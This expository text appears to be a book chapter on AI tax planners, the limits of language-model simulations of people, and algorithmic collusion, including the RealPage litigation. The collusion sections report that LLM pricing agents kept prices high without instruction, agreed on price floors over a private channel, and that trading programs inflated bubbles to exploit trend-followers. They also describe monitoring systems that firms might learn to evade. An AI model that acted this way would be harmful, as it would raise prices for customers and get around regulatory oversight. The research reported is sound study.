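Zheng, Trott and colleagues, most of them at the software company Salesforce, applied this method to income tax in *The AI Economist* (2020). In their simulation, four agents move around a map, gather and trade wood and stone, and build houses. Each house earns its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the builder's skill. An agent's reward rises with its coins and falls with its effort, and an extra coin is worth less to an agent that already has many. Without being assigned jobs, the two least skilled agents learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

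A game has 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, which the researchers copied from the US tax code and converted into coins. Each rate applies only to the part of an agent's income that falls within that bracket. Under the US rates that the researchers used for comparison, an agent that earned 50 coins would pay 10 per cent on the first 9.7, 12 per cent on the next 29.8 and 22 per cent on the last 10.5, a total of about 6.9 coins. At the end of the year, the simulation divides the tax revenue equally among the agents.

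The planner's score is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality comes from the Gini coefficient, adjusted for the number of agents, N:

score = total coins × (1 − Gini × N/(N − 1))

Suppose three agents have 100 coins each and the fourth has 700. The Gini coefficient is 0.45, so equality is 0.4 and the score is 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. If a tax discouraged some work but left three agents with 150 coins each and the fourth with 450, the total would fall from 1,000 to 900, but equality would rise to about 0.67 and the score to 600.

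To keep the two levels from disturbing each other too much, the researchers trained in stages:

1. The agents learned to gather, trade and build without any taxes.
2. The researchers introduced taxes gradually, raising the highest permitted rate from 10 to 100 per cent.
3. The planner and the agents then learned together. The planner received a bonus for varying its choices, so that it explored many tax schedules before settling on one.

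The main competitor was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate at each level of income in an economy where everyone decides only once how much to work:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)

Here G is the weight the planner puts on people above that income, and α depends on how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. The best rate is lower when people's income responds more strongly.

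After training, the AI planner scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula, which came second. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. Its tax schedule was unusual, with a high rate on the highest incomes and a lower rate on incomes just below them.

In a second paper titled *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) checked the method in a case with a known answer. In an economy of 100 agents who each made a single choice, the planner's taxes closely matched those of the Saez formula. In the building game, the planner beat the formula by 12 per cent with four agents and by 8.6 per cent with ten. This comparison was fairer than the 2020 one because the researchers gave the formula whichever elasticity worked best instead of estimating it from the agents' incomes.

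That best elasticity was about 3, whereas the usual statistical estimate would have been 0.87. With G at 0.2 and α at 2, the formula gives a tax rate of 31 per cent for an elasticity of 0.87 and 12 per cent for an elasticity of 3. Much of the gap arises because the agents depend on one another, while the Saez formula assumes that people's responses don't affect each other. When a high tax discourages the best builder, that builder buys less wood and stone, and the poorest agents lose income even though they never pay the high rate.

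The agents also learned on their own to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low earnings. Suppose a schedule takes 50 per cent of the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20 per cent of the rest. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, but one that earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 70. The agents didn't alternate under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income and therefore penalise uneven earnings.

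In 2020, the researchers also tested a tax schedule from the AI planner on people, who played for real money in groups of four. It did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and better than every alternative on a second measure that gives more weight to the poorest players. This was encouraging because the planner had never been exposed to human players. But the 16 per cent advantage did not reappear. The researchers had picked a steadier schedule for this test, which had only roughly matched Saez in simulation, and they had removed trading because people found it too hard to use. So nobody has tested whether the 16 per cent gain would carry over. People also behaved differently from the agents, and more often blocked one another's way to the wood and stone.

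### Letting people vote on the rule

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) changed both the planner's objective and the simulated people. They trained the planner to win votes, using simulated players that imitated real ones. This work preceded the DeepMind team's manager for shared flowers.

Four players each receive some coins every round, and one of them usually gets more than the others. Each player decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides the fund among them. The researchers compared the AI's rule with three simple ones, which they named after political philosophies. The table shows how each of these would divide the fund if the richer player put in 5 of 10 coins and each poorer player put in both of their coins.

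| Rule for dividing the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the AI's rule against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins put in ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins put in ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

Each rule has a weakness. Equal shares reward players who put in nothing, and the libertarian rule keeps the rich player rich. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5, so richer players tend to hold back and the fund shrinks.

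The researchers trained their planner in much the same way as the flower manager, except that the imitations also voted and the planner searched for the rule that won the most votes. New groups of people then played under this rule and a rival one, and voted on which to use for a final, paid game. The researchers used this data to improve the imitations and repeated the process.

The resulting rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returns almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It won a majority against all three rivals, but when the players' starting coins were most unequal, it got 47.4 per cent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is too close to call. It won 63.3 per cent of votes against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid for each vote they won.

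A second planner also bears on the third premise. The researchers trained it in the same way, but on simulated players who rationally maximised their own earnings. It took most of the fund from the richer player and gave it to the poorer ones, who were in the majority. When real people played under this rule, the rich players soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off. The rule from the planner trained on imitations of people was preferred by 57.2 per cent of participants. When all players started with the same number of coins, the two rules did about equally well, so rational agents were good enough stand-ins for people in this simplest case but misleading in the more realistic case where players started with unequal amounts.

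### Planners and workers built from language models

Later projects used language models as both the simulated workers and the tax planner. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li et al., 2025) gave up to 100 copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the roles of American workers. Their earning power followed a realistic spread based on census data, and each had a short biography. One, for example, was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. The workers chose their weekly hours, and another copy of the model set the tax rates after reading a record of the rates it had tried and how well they had worked.

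The planner's taxes raised the researchers' measure of social welfare by 93 per cent compared with actual US rates. Karten and colleagues present their planner as improving on Saez's solutions, but in their detailed results a tuned Saez schedule raised welfare more, by 114 per cent. The tuning started from the AI planner's schedule, so the planner contributed to that result too.

Neither percentage forecasts results for the United States, and a large part of the gain may come from how this version of the simulation treats dissatisfaction. The language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with the taxes, and the researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that a rate one bracket out of line would halve a worker's utility. A planner can therefore double some workers' utility just by satisfying them.

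Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, stay closer to real data. Their simulated households imitate the behaviour of households in survey records, and they fitted the rest of the model to national statistics. The simulated distribution of household spending overlaps with the real one by 94.9 per cent, and the model's one-year forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were within 0.8 per cent of the actual figures. The model was worse at predicting changes in working hours and sudden turning points such as the pandemic.

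The researchers then let a language model choose tax policies for 2025. When it could first test policies in the simulator, simulated GDP was 8.89 per cent higher than when it chose without testing them, and 10.29 per cent higher in a scenario with an epidemic. Because the GDP was also simulated, this shows only that testing policies in the simulator helps a planner do well in a simulation. The forecasts for 2024 are better evidence about the real economy, but a year without a turning point is easy to forecast, and a tax reform is meant to change what the economy would otherwise do.

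### Simulated people and real ones

The vote between the two planners in the Democratic AI study supports Morris's 2017 objection that real people are not consistently rational. It also suggests that training the simulated people on human behaviour could answer that objection. Language models seem to offer a shortcut because they have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

Language models have so far been uneven substitutes for people in simulations. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 openly available models on classic experiments with well-known human results. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, 8 of the 11 models with usable results started out contributing about as much as people do, but none matched people by the end. In one model, changing the order in which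 the instructions listed two options lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points. Bin Tareaf concludes that such simulations support "exploratory claims and no more". All the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the best current models might do better.

Some results are more favourable. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments with simulated participants. The simulations correctly predicted which way each treatment moved people's choices, but could be wrong about how far. Training on human data also helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies new to the model, its predictions were 26 per cent closer to the real spread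 of answers than before the training.

But in most of these experiments, people give a single answer. In an economy, one person's spending is another's income, so small errors in behaviour can add up. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) examined this in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, using a simulated town based on the lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal. A hundred language-model agents worked shifts, bought food and ran some of the town's 762 businesses, while the researchers tracked every rupee.

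They compared two-week runs with few tourists to runs with twelve times as many arrivals.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Total wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a new price | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

Almost none of the extra money reached workers, whose pay fell from 90 to 20 per cent of revenue. In another set of runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Nearly two weeks later, the agents still held 96.7 per cent of the money. Regmi and colleagues estimate that the agents spent 3 to 4 per cent of it, while households in studies of real windfalls typically spend 20 to 50 per cent.

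Many real restaurants would also keep their menu prices unchanged for two weeks, and studies of real windfalls often follow households for months. The researchers say their setup partly caused the steady prices, because menus started out fixed and owners seldom used the tool for changing them. Reminding owners that they could raise wages might have changed the outcome, but the researchers didn't try it. The flat wage bill is harder to explain, because a real town with that many more customers would need more hours of work.

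More worrying for a planner, every outcome the researchers measured changed when they replaced the model behind the agents, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b. Median wealth fell by 23 per cent, and 62 per cent more agents moved up or down the wealth ranking. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. An official who tested a cash handout in this town would conclude that handouts don't stimulate spending, but might reach another conclusion with a different model. The agents in Pokhara hoarded their windfalls, whereas *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that language models value immediate rewards more than people do, which would suggest that they spend windfalls too quickly. Language models seem to differ from people in ways that vary with the model and the setting, so a planner can't correct for the difference with a single adjustment.

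### People who respond to the policy

A simulation that perfectly imitates how people behave today could still mislead a planner. The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that policies change what people expect, and so change the patterns economists use to predict a policy's effects. Suppose a government finds that households spend half of any unexpected tax rebate, and then decides to pay a rebate every December. Households will soon expect the rebate and plan their spending around it, so the old figure will no longer apply.

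Zheng and colleagues say that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its agents learn afresh how to respond to each tax. This is partly right, since nobody programmed the agents to bunch their income into alternate years, and records from an economy without such a tax would not have revealed this behaviour. But the agents can respond only with the actions that the simulation gives them, so they can't emigrate, retrain, hide income or vote the planner out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes that the ranking of the tax systems holds only if people have no responses outside the modelled ones.

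The reply also has a drawback, because simulated agents tend to be either adaptable or lifelike, but not both. Agents that learn from scratch can adapt to a new policy, but they are the rational gain-seekers that Morris objected to. Those that imitate people, like the agents in the Democratic AI study and in Mi and colleagues' model, are more lifelike, but they imitate behaviour under the old rules.

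Language models may not escape this dilemma, even though they have absorbed human habits and can also reason about a new rule. Bin Tareaf ran a related test using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally, both get nothing after a refusal. In a changed version, the second player received 40 points for refusing, and so should have turned down any offer below 40. Only one model, the only one trained to reason, set its minimum acceptable offer correctly. Two others moved theirs in the wrong direction. More capable models would probably respond to the new payoffs correctly, since the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested were good at finding the strategy that the rules reward. But people often refuse low offers out of anger, even when it costs them money, so a model that always maximizes its payoff would not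 predict their behavior accurately.

A more practical reply is to keep changes small. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) recounts an argument that a modest policy change may escape the critique because the public would take a long time to notice it. This suggests that simulations are more reliable for adjusting a tax rate by a point or two than for designing a new tax system, although they would be most useful for new systems, where other evidence is scarcest. The Democratic AI team's approach may be better. They put people under the new rule, recorded what they did and retrained the models that imitated them. A government could do the same with pilot schemes, but it would lose much of the speed that made simulation attractive.

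### Knowledge that nobody has collected

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the facts a planner needs are spread among many people. A shopkeeper knows which customers will pay late, and a shipping agent knows which boat will leave half empty. Prices let people use such facts without reporting them. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users around the world use less of it, though most never learn why it became scarce.

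Hayek was arguing against economists who thought that a central office could run an economy by solving enough equations. One of them, Oskar Lange, replied in 1967 that computers had settled the matter, and described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. Modern AI makes Lange's reply look stronger, because a planner can now process sales records, satellite images and written complaints on a scale far beyond what was possible then.

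However, more computing power doesn't solve the problem of facts that are unrecorded or misreported. A baker may not know what they would pay for flour until the price rises and they have to choose between a smaller loaf and a more expensive one. People also have reasons to misreport what they do know. For example, a factory manager may ask for more steel than the factory needs. And as firms adopt AI themselves, they will have more options and change their plans more often, so the planner will have more to track.

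How much Hayek's argument matters depends on what the planner decides. Zheng and colleagues' planner has no data on how skilled the agents are or how hard they work. It sets seven tax rates and leaves each agent to decide what to do, as a toll leaves each driver to decide whether the quicker road is worth the money. Under such a planner, people can still use what they know. Hayek did not object to general rules that apply to everyone. His argument is much stronger against planners that tell people what to produce or give each person a separate allocation, like the manager that divided the flowers.

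Even so, a planner that only sets tax rates needs to know how people will respond to them, and that knowledge is dispersed too. In the simulation, the planner could see every agent's position, materials and coins, and every offer in the market, and watch the responses over hundreds of millions of simulated steps. A real tax office sees yearly returns, which arrive some time after the income was earned and may be incomplete.

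### Choosing what to maximise

A planner could predict everything correctly and still pursue the wrong goal. Maximizing equality times productivity, for example, can favor outcomes that few supporters of redistribution would accept. In the earlier example, three agents have 100 coins and the fourth has 700, for a score of 400. If all four had 101 coins, the score would be 404. A planner maximizing this score would therefore choose the second economy, even though three agents would gain only one coin each and the fourth would lose 599. The score also ignores effort, so a tax that made everyone work much longer for a few extra coins would count as an improvement.

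The choice of score also affects which policy does best. In the 2021 simulations, the Saez formula always beat the US tax schedule when the score was the agents' total utility, weighted towards the poor, but the US schedule often did better when the score was equality times productivity. An official who reported only that "the AI found the best tax" would be hiding the choice of score, which is the most political decision in the exercise.

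One reply is that people who use a machine must at least write their goal down, and can run it again with a different one. Another, from Koster and colleagues, is to let people vote on the results so that no researcher has to choose the goal, though whether the public gets a say depends on who runs the planner. Voting works well in a game where everyone affected has a vote and has tried both rules. It is harder to apply to taxes, because they also affect children and people not yet born, and because few voters have lived under the alternative. Majorities can also exploit minorities, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. In one of Karten and colleagues' three-worker simulations, two workers kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up about a quarter worse off.

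### Which uses survive

These objections rule out the most ambitious use, in which a government adopts whatever tax the simulation recommends and counts on the predicted gain. None of the main teams proposes this. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for real-world policy, and Koster and colleagues reject the idea of an "AI government".

Simulations are more reliable for modest uses, such as finding loopholes. The avoidance trick that agents found in the AI Economist exploits a real flaw in any yearly tax whose rates fall as income rises. A tax lawyer can confirm the flaw with simple arithmetic, whether or not the agents resemble people. A ministry could therefore have AI agents search a draft law for loopholes and check each one by hand. Finding none would prove little, because real taxpayers have more options and better advice.

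Simulations can also show that a theory depends on a doubtful assumption. The Saez formula did worse once the agents traded with one another. The simulation can't show how much trade matters in real economies, but the result gives economists a reason to study that using real data.

Simulations can also help researchers choose what to test on people, and Zhu and colleagues recommend simulated participants for this. The simulation only has to get the direction of an effect right fairly often. If a ministry has 200 ideas for a savings scheme and money for five trials, even a mediocre simulation is better than picking at random. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on jobs, likewise treats simulated workers as a way to generate and stress-test hypotheses alongside existing methods.

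For plain forecasting, a single prompt to a language model may work better than a crowd of simulated people. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared two ways of predicting the outcomes of real policy decisions, one using separate agents to play the parties involved and the other using a single prompt that asked the model to consider all the parties at once. The single prompt did better with all three models tested, and examples of past decisions helped more than detailed descriptions of the parties.

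An online marketplace whose sellers use pricing programs could test a policy more easily than a ministry, because it could try a new fee on copies of those programs. It would have to repeat the test whenever a seller switched to another model, since changing the model in the simulated town altered every result.

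## When cooperation among sellers becomes collusion

Restraint that would save a shared fishery can harm customers in a market. If sellers on an online marketplace used programs that learned not to undercut one another, the sellers would be colluding, and every customer would pay more.

### When a high price can last

Suppose n sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Sellers tied for the lowest price share the customers equally. The sellers together earn M dollars a day if they all charge the price a monopolist would choose. Each seller values a dollar tomorrow at δ dollars today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

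1. A seller who keeps to the high price earns M/n every day. This is worth M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals M/(n × (1 − δ)).
2. A seller who undercuts the others by a cent wins all the customers and earns almost M, but only for one day.
3. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything again.
4. Keeping to the high price is at least as good as undercutting if M/(n × (1 − δ)) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

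Two sellers can therefore keep the price high if δ is at least 1/2. Three sellers need a δ of at least 2/3, and eight need at least 7/8, because a seller with a smaller share of the customers has more to gain by taking the rest.

Most firms are patient enough to collude. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a dollar next year is worth about 95 cents today, so up to 21 sellers who changed their prices once a year could satisfy the condition. If they changed prices daily, δ would be about 0.99987 and the limit roughly 7,500 sellers. Markets with thousands of sellers rarely behave like monopolies, so something other than impatience must usually prevent collusion.

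The condition shows only that a high price can be an equilibrium. Selling at cost is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. To sustain a high price, sellers who can't talk to each other have to settle on the same one, tell a deliberate price cut from a mistake, and expect their rivals to retaliate. They also have to keep new sellers out. All this is hard for people, especially in larger groups, and some of it might be easier for pricing programs.

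### Agreement, tacit collusion and shared software

The owners of two petrol stations could collude explicitly by agreeing not to charge less than a certain price. They could also collude tacitly, without any contact, if each watched the other's prices and expected a price cut to start a price war. Or both could hand their pricing to the same outside service, which could keep their prices high without the owners ever contacting each other. Lawyers call this last arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) explains that the shared supplier is the hub of a wheel and its agreements with its customers are the spokes.

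Competition law generally prohibits sellers from agreeing on high prices, but not from charging them. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", which are forms of coordination that fall short of an agreement. A station owner who sees a rival's price and independently decides to match it breaks neither law. The law allows this partly because a court can punish two owners for making a deal, but can't sensibly order one of them to ignore the other's prices. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) gives another reason: regulators have assumed people would find it very hard to sustain collusion without communicating.

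### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption on programs that used Q-learning. Unlike the DeepMind agents in Gathering, which learned by the same rule, these programs could respond to the previous round's prices. They learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one program cut its price, the other did too, and over the following rounds both gradually returned to the high price. This punishment is milder than the endless price war in the derivation, but it was enough to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues found similar results when they varied the sellers' costs, demand and the number of sellers.

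Critics doubted that this could happen outside a simulation. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. If each round were one day's price, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but it would need a good model of its rivals. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) adds that competitors could easily exploit such programs.

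Some of the high prices may also be accidents of the learning method. A program that tries a price cut at a bad moment may stop trying it, much as the cars in Carissimo and colleagues' simulation stopped taking a fast road. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites several studies that trace apparently collusive prices to too little exploration or to the learning rule itself. The punishments count against this explanation for Calvano and colleagues' programs, since a program that had failed to discover price cuts wouldn't have learned to retaliate against them. Customers pay the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, because better learning should correct an accident but might make punishment more effective.

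### Language models as sellers

The objection about training time largely doesn't apply to language models, because a firm can buy one already trained. In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each copy saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

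The copies consistently charged more than the competitive price, and how much more depended on the wording of their instructions. One version of the instructions repeated that profit was the main goal, while the other mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. The first version led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked, copies given that version also answered that lower prices sell more. The difference therefore came from emphasis, which would be very hard for a regulator to police.

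Fish and colleagues then tested whether worries about price wars kept prices up. When they rewound the simulation and replaced a copy's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the copy set a substantially higher price. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. The notes therefore influence the prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes mentioned a price war, so this worry probably explains only part of the result. The main findings also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

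Real competitors will often use different models. Lee put four sellers in a similar market for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning set to the minimum: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The last column below shows the sellers' profit on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive level and 100 per cent is the monopoly level.

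| Sellers | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, and the sellers earned less than competitive sellers would. A regulator who looked only at profits would miss the high prices.

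Mixing models didn't reliably protect customers either. Prices were close to competitive with one seller of each kind, but the mixture of Gemini and Claude came closest to a full monopoly. Gemini always opened at a high price and soon stopped lowering it, which kept the market's price up. Its Claude and DeepSeek rivals charged slightly less and earned more. A law that penalized the seller who raised the price would therefore punish Gemini's user and leave most of the gain with the others.

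The derivation depends on the threat of punishment, which was mostly missing here. Once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five. A seller who cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others hold theirs raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. A program more willing to undercut could have exploited these sellers for a long time, so their high prices look more like habit than strategy. More capable models might undercut them, or might learn to punish undercutting properly.

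Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Human competitors who exchanged such messages would be breaking the law in most countries.

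Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public price list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence of it than a written price floor. Fierce competition would also lead sellers with identical costs to charge the same price, just above wholesale, and copies of one model tend to make the same choices even in situations unrelated to price. Still, closing the private channel clearly didn't make the agents set their prices independently.

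### Petrol stations in Germany

The most informative study of a real market, by the economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024), examined German petrol stations. As Lee recounts, they looked at places with two competing stations and found that profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software merely predicted demand better, a single adopter should have gained too. The result suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations.

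It doesn't show how they did so. The researchers had no list of adopters and inferred the dates from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They also couldn't inspect the programs for a punishment strategy. Programs that had learned only to match prices quickly could also raise prices, because a station has little reason to offer a discount if its rival will match it within minutes.

### Traders that hold back

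Traders in a financial market can collude by trading less. Suppose a few funds learn that a share priced at $100 will soon be worth $110. Each purchase raises the price. If they all rush to buy, the price soon approaches $110 and little profit remains, whereas a cartel would buy slowly and share a larger profit.

Dou and colleagues simulated such a market, with Q-learning programs as the informed funds. The other participants were a market maker, who set the price, and two groups that traded without the funds' information. One of these groups, the noise traders, bought and sold at random. The programs earned more than competitive funds would, without communicating, and they did so in two ways.

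- With little random trading, a program could learn from the price whether others were holding back. The programs traded cautiously, but a large movement in the price triggered a period of aggressive trading, which reduced everyone's profit. The threat of this discouraged each program from buying too much.
- With a lot of random trading, the price was too noisy for that. The programs still held back, because they had learned badly. If an aggressive strategy happened to meet bad luck, a program dropped it and didn't find out that it was profitable on average. Good luck had no such lasting effect, because the program kept using the strategy until its results averaged out.

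Goldstein calls the first case "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The programs didn't collude at intermediate levels of noise. Both kinds of collusion made it harder for others to trade without moving the price, and made the price reflect the share's value less accurately.

A better algorithm might break up the second kind of collusion. The first fund to adopt one would profit until the others caught up, so it seems unlikely to last unless the funds have some way to punish upgrades. Dou and colleagues think it improbable that any fund would upgrade, because the others would follow and all would lose their profits, but the same reasoning would imply that no seller ever starts a price war.

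In later work, the three researchers gave the programs the ability to plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), published in October, presents the result as a way for AI speculators to manipulate "positive-feedback investors", who buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling. According to Goldstein, the scheme works roughly as follows:

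1. Good news raises the true value of a share.
2. The programs buy together and push the price above that value.
3. Trend-following investors see the price rising and buy too.
4. The programs sell at the inflated price, which then falls back to the true value.

The abstract of Dou (2026), *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gives two reasons why colluding to create a price bubble is harder than ordinary collusion. Once the price is far too high, each program would gain by selling before the others do. And if no bubble forms, a program that didn't take part is hard to punish. The simulated programs overcame both problems with rules that responded to price movements, and they made the market much less stable when trend-following was strong.

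Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because being in a laboratory doesn't itself change how a program behaves. But laboratories and markets differ in other ways. The informed programs in the collusion study all used the same algorithm and settings, while a real fund faces rivals with other methods and a market that keeps changing. Market data can't yet show whether the results carry over because, as Goldstein acknowledges, outsiders don't know which traders use which algorithms.

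### The RealPage case

The main legal test so far concerns rents. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Landlords supplied data about their apartments and leases, and the software suggested a rent for each apartment, which they could accept or change. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They alleged that the software had enabled the landlords to collude and raise rents.

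A landlord may buy such software for the innocent reason that it may estimate demand better than a manager would. Collusion becomes a concern when competing landlords use the same service and it learns from all their private data. It could then recommend the rents that are best for the landlords as a group, even if none of them had asked for that. The US Justice Department sued RealPage separately in 2024, objecting in particular to its use of competing landlords' private data. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to limits on using such data.

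In July 2026, the renters' law firms, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced proposed settlements of $359.9 million. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed for the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The companies that settled denied wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices. According to a filing of 15 October 2026, the federal court in Nashville has approved the settlements as fair. The District of Columbia has pursued its own claims and settled with two more landlords, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

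The Nashville court approved the RealPage settlements without deciding whether the landlords had colluded, so its approval sets no precedent on when using a shared pricing service amounts to an agreement. A legal expert told Strupp that the outcome was "not the final word necessarily". In 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had separately licensed the same pricing software. Courts may therefore treat shared software differently from shared private data.

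They leave an even larger gap for independent programs. The renters could at least point to contracts with a common supplier and data that competitors had shared through it. If each landlord had bought a different program, and those programs had learned from public listings to keep rents high, the renters would have had much less evidence to show a court.

### Remedies and their test results

Goldstein suggests that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent. One alternative is to hold firms responsible for whatever strategy their software adopts. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, told a conference in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But even a careful shopkeeper may have no way to check whether the software will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude,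 it said no. Testing the program in a simulated market would be more informative than asking it, though the result could depend on how the instructions are worded or which rivals it faces.

A simpler remedy is to tell the program not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this with outside enforcement in simulated Cournot markets, where firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on total output. Two language models each ran a firm that could make several products. They could collude by dividing the products between them, so that each had a near-monopoly on the products it made.

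The enforcement system, which the researchers call a governance graph, is a public list of the situations a firm can be in, such as good standing or under sanction, and of what moves it from one to another. It works in a loop:

1. One program, the oracle, checks the public market results for signs of coordination and opens a case if it finds them.
2. The published rules determine which penalties apply, and how a firm can return to good standing.
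3. Another program, the controller, imposes the penalty and records it in a log that nobody can alter.

The system never changes a firm's decisions directly. It makes collusion less profitable, as a toll does for a crowded road.

The researchers ran 90 simulations under each set of rules. Half of the pairings used two copies of one model, and half used models from different companies. Without any rules, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. With the governance graph, 5.6 per cent did, and the average score on the researchers' collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. A written ban in the models' instructions produced no reliable improvement.

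This is good evidence that penalties influence these models more than a written ban does, but weaker evidence that the system would work against sellers trying to evade it. The oracle checks market results for signs of coordination, and the researchers also judged success by market results. Firms that learned which signs the oracle checks for might collude in some other way. In a real market, somebody would also need the authority to impose the penalties.

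A marketplace has that authority over its own sellers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that give sellers more exposure to customers when they cut their prices. In simulations with Q-learning sellers, such rules could benefit customers, but the most effective ones took past behaviour into account and treated sellers unequally. The rules work only if the marketplace's owner wants low prices, and an owner that takes a percentage of every sale may not.

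### Telling collusion from useful cooperation

Any of these remedies could also stop cooperation that people want. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list this "boundary problem" among the open challenges in controlling collusion, and it already arises in their market. Some specialisation there is harmless, because it is efficient for the firm that makes a product more cheaply to make more of it. The researchers therefore measure only the specialisation beyond what competition would produce. They can calculate that baseline in a simulation, but a regulator would have to argue about it with the firms.

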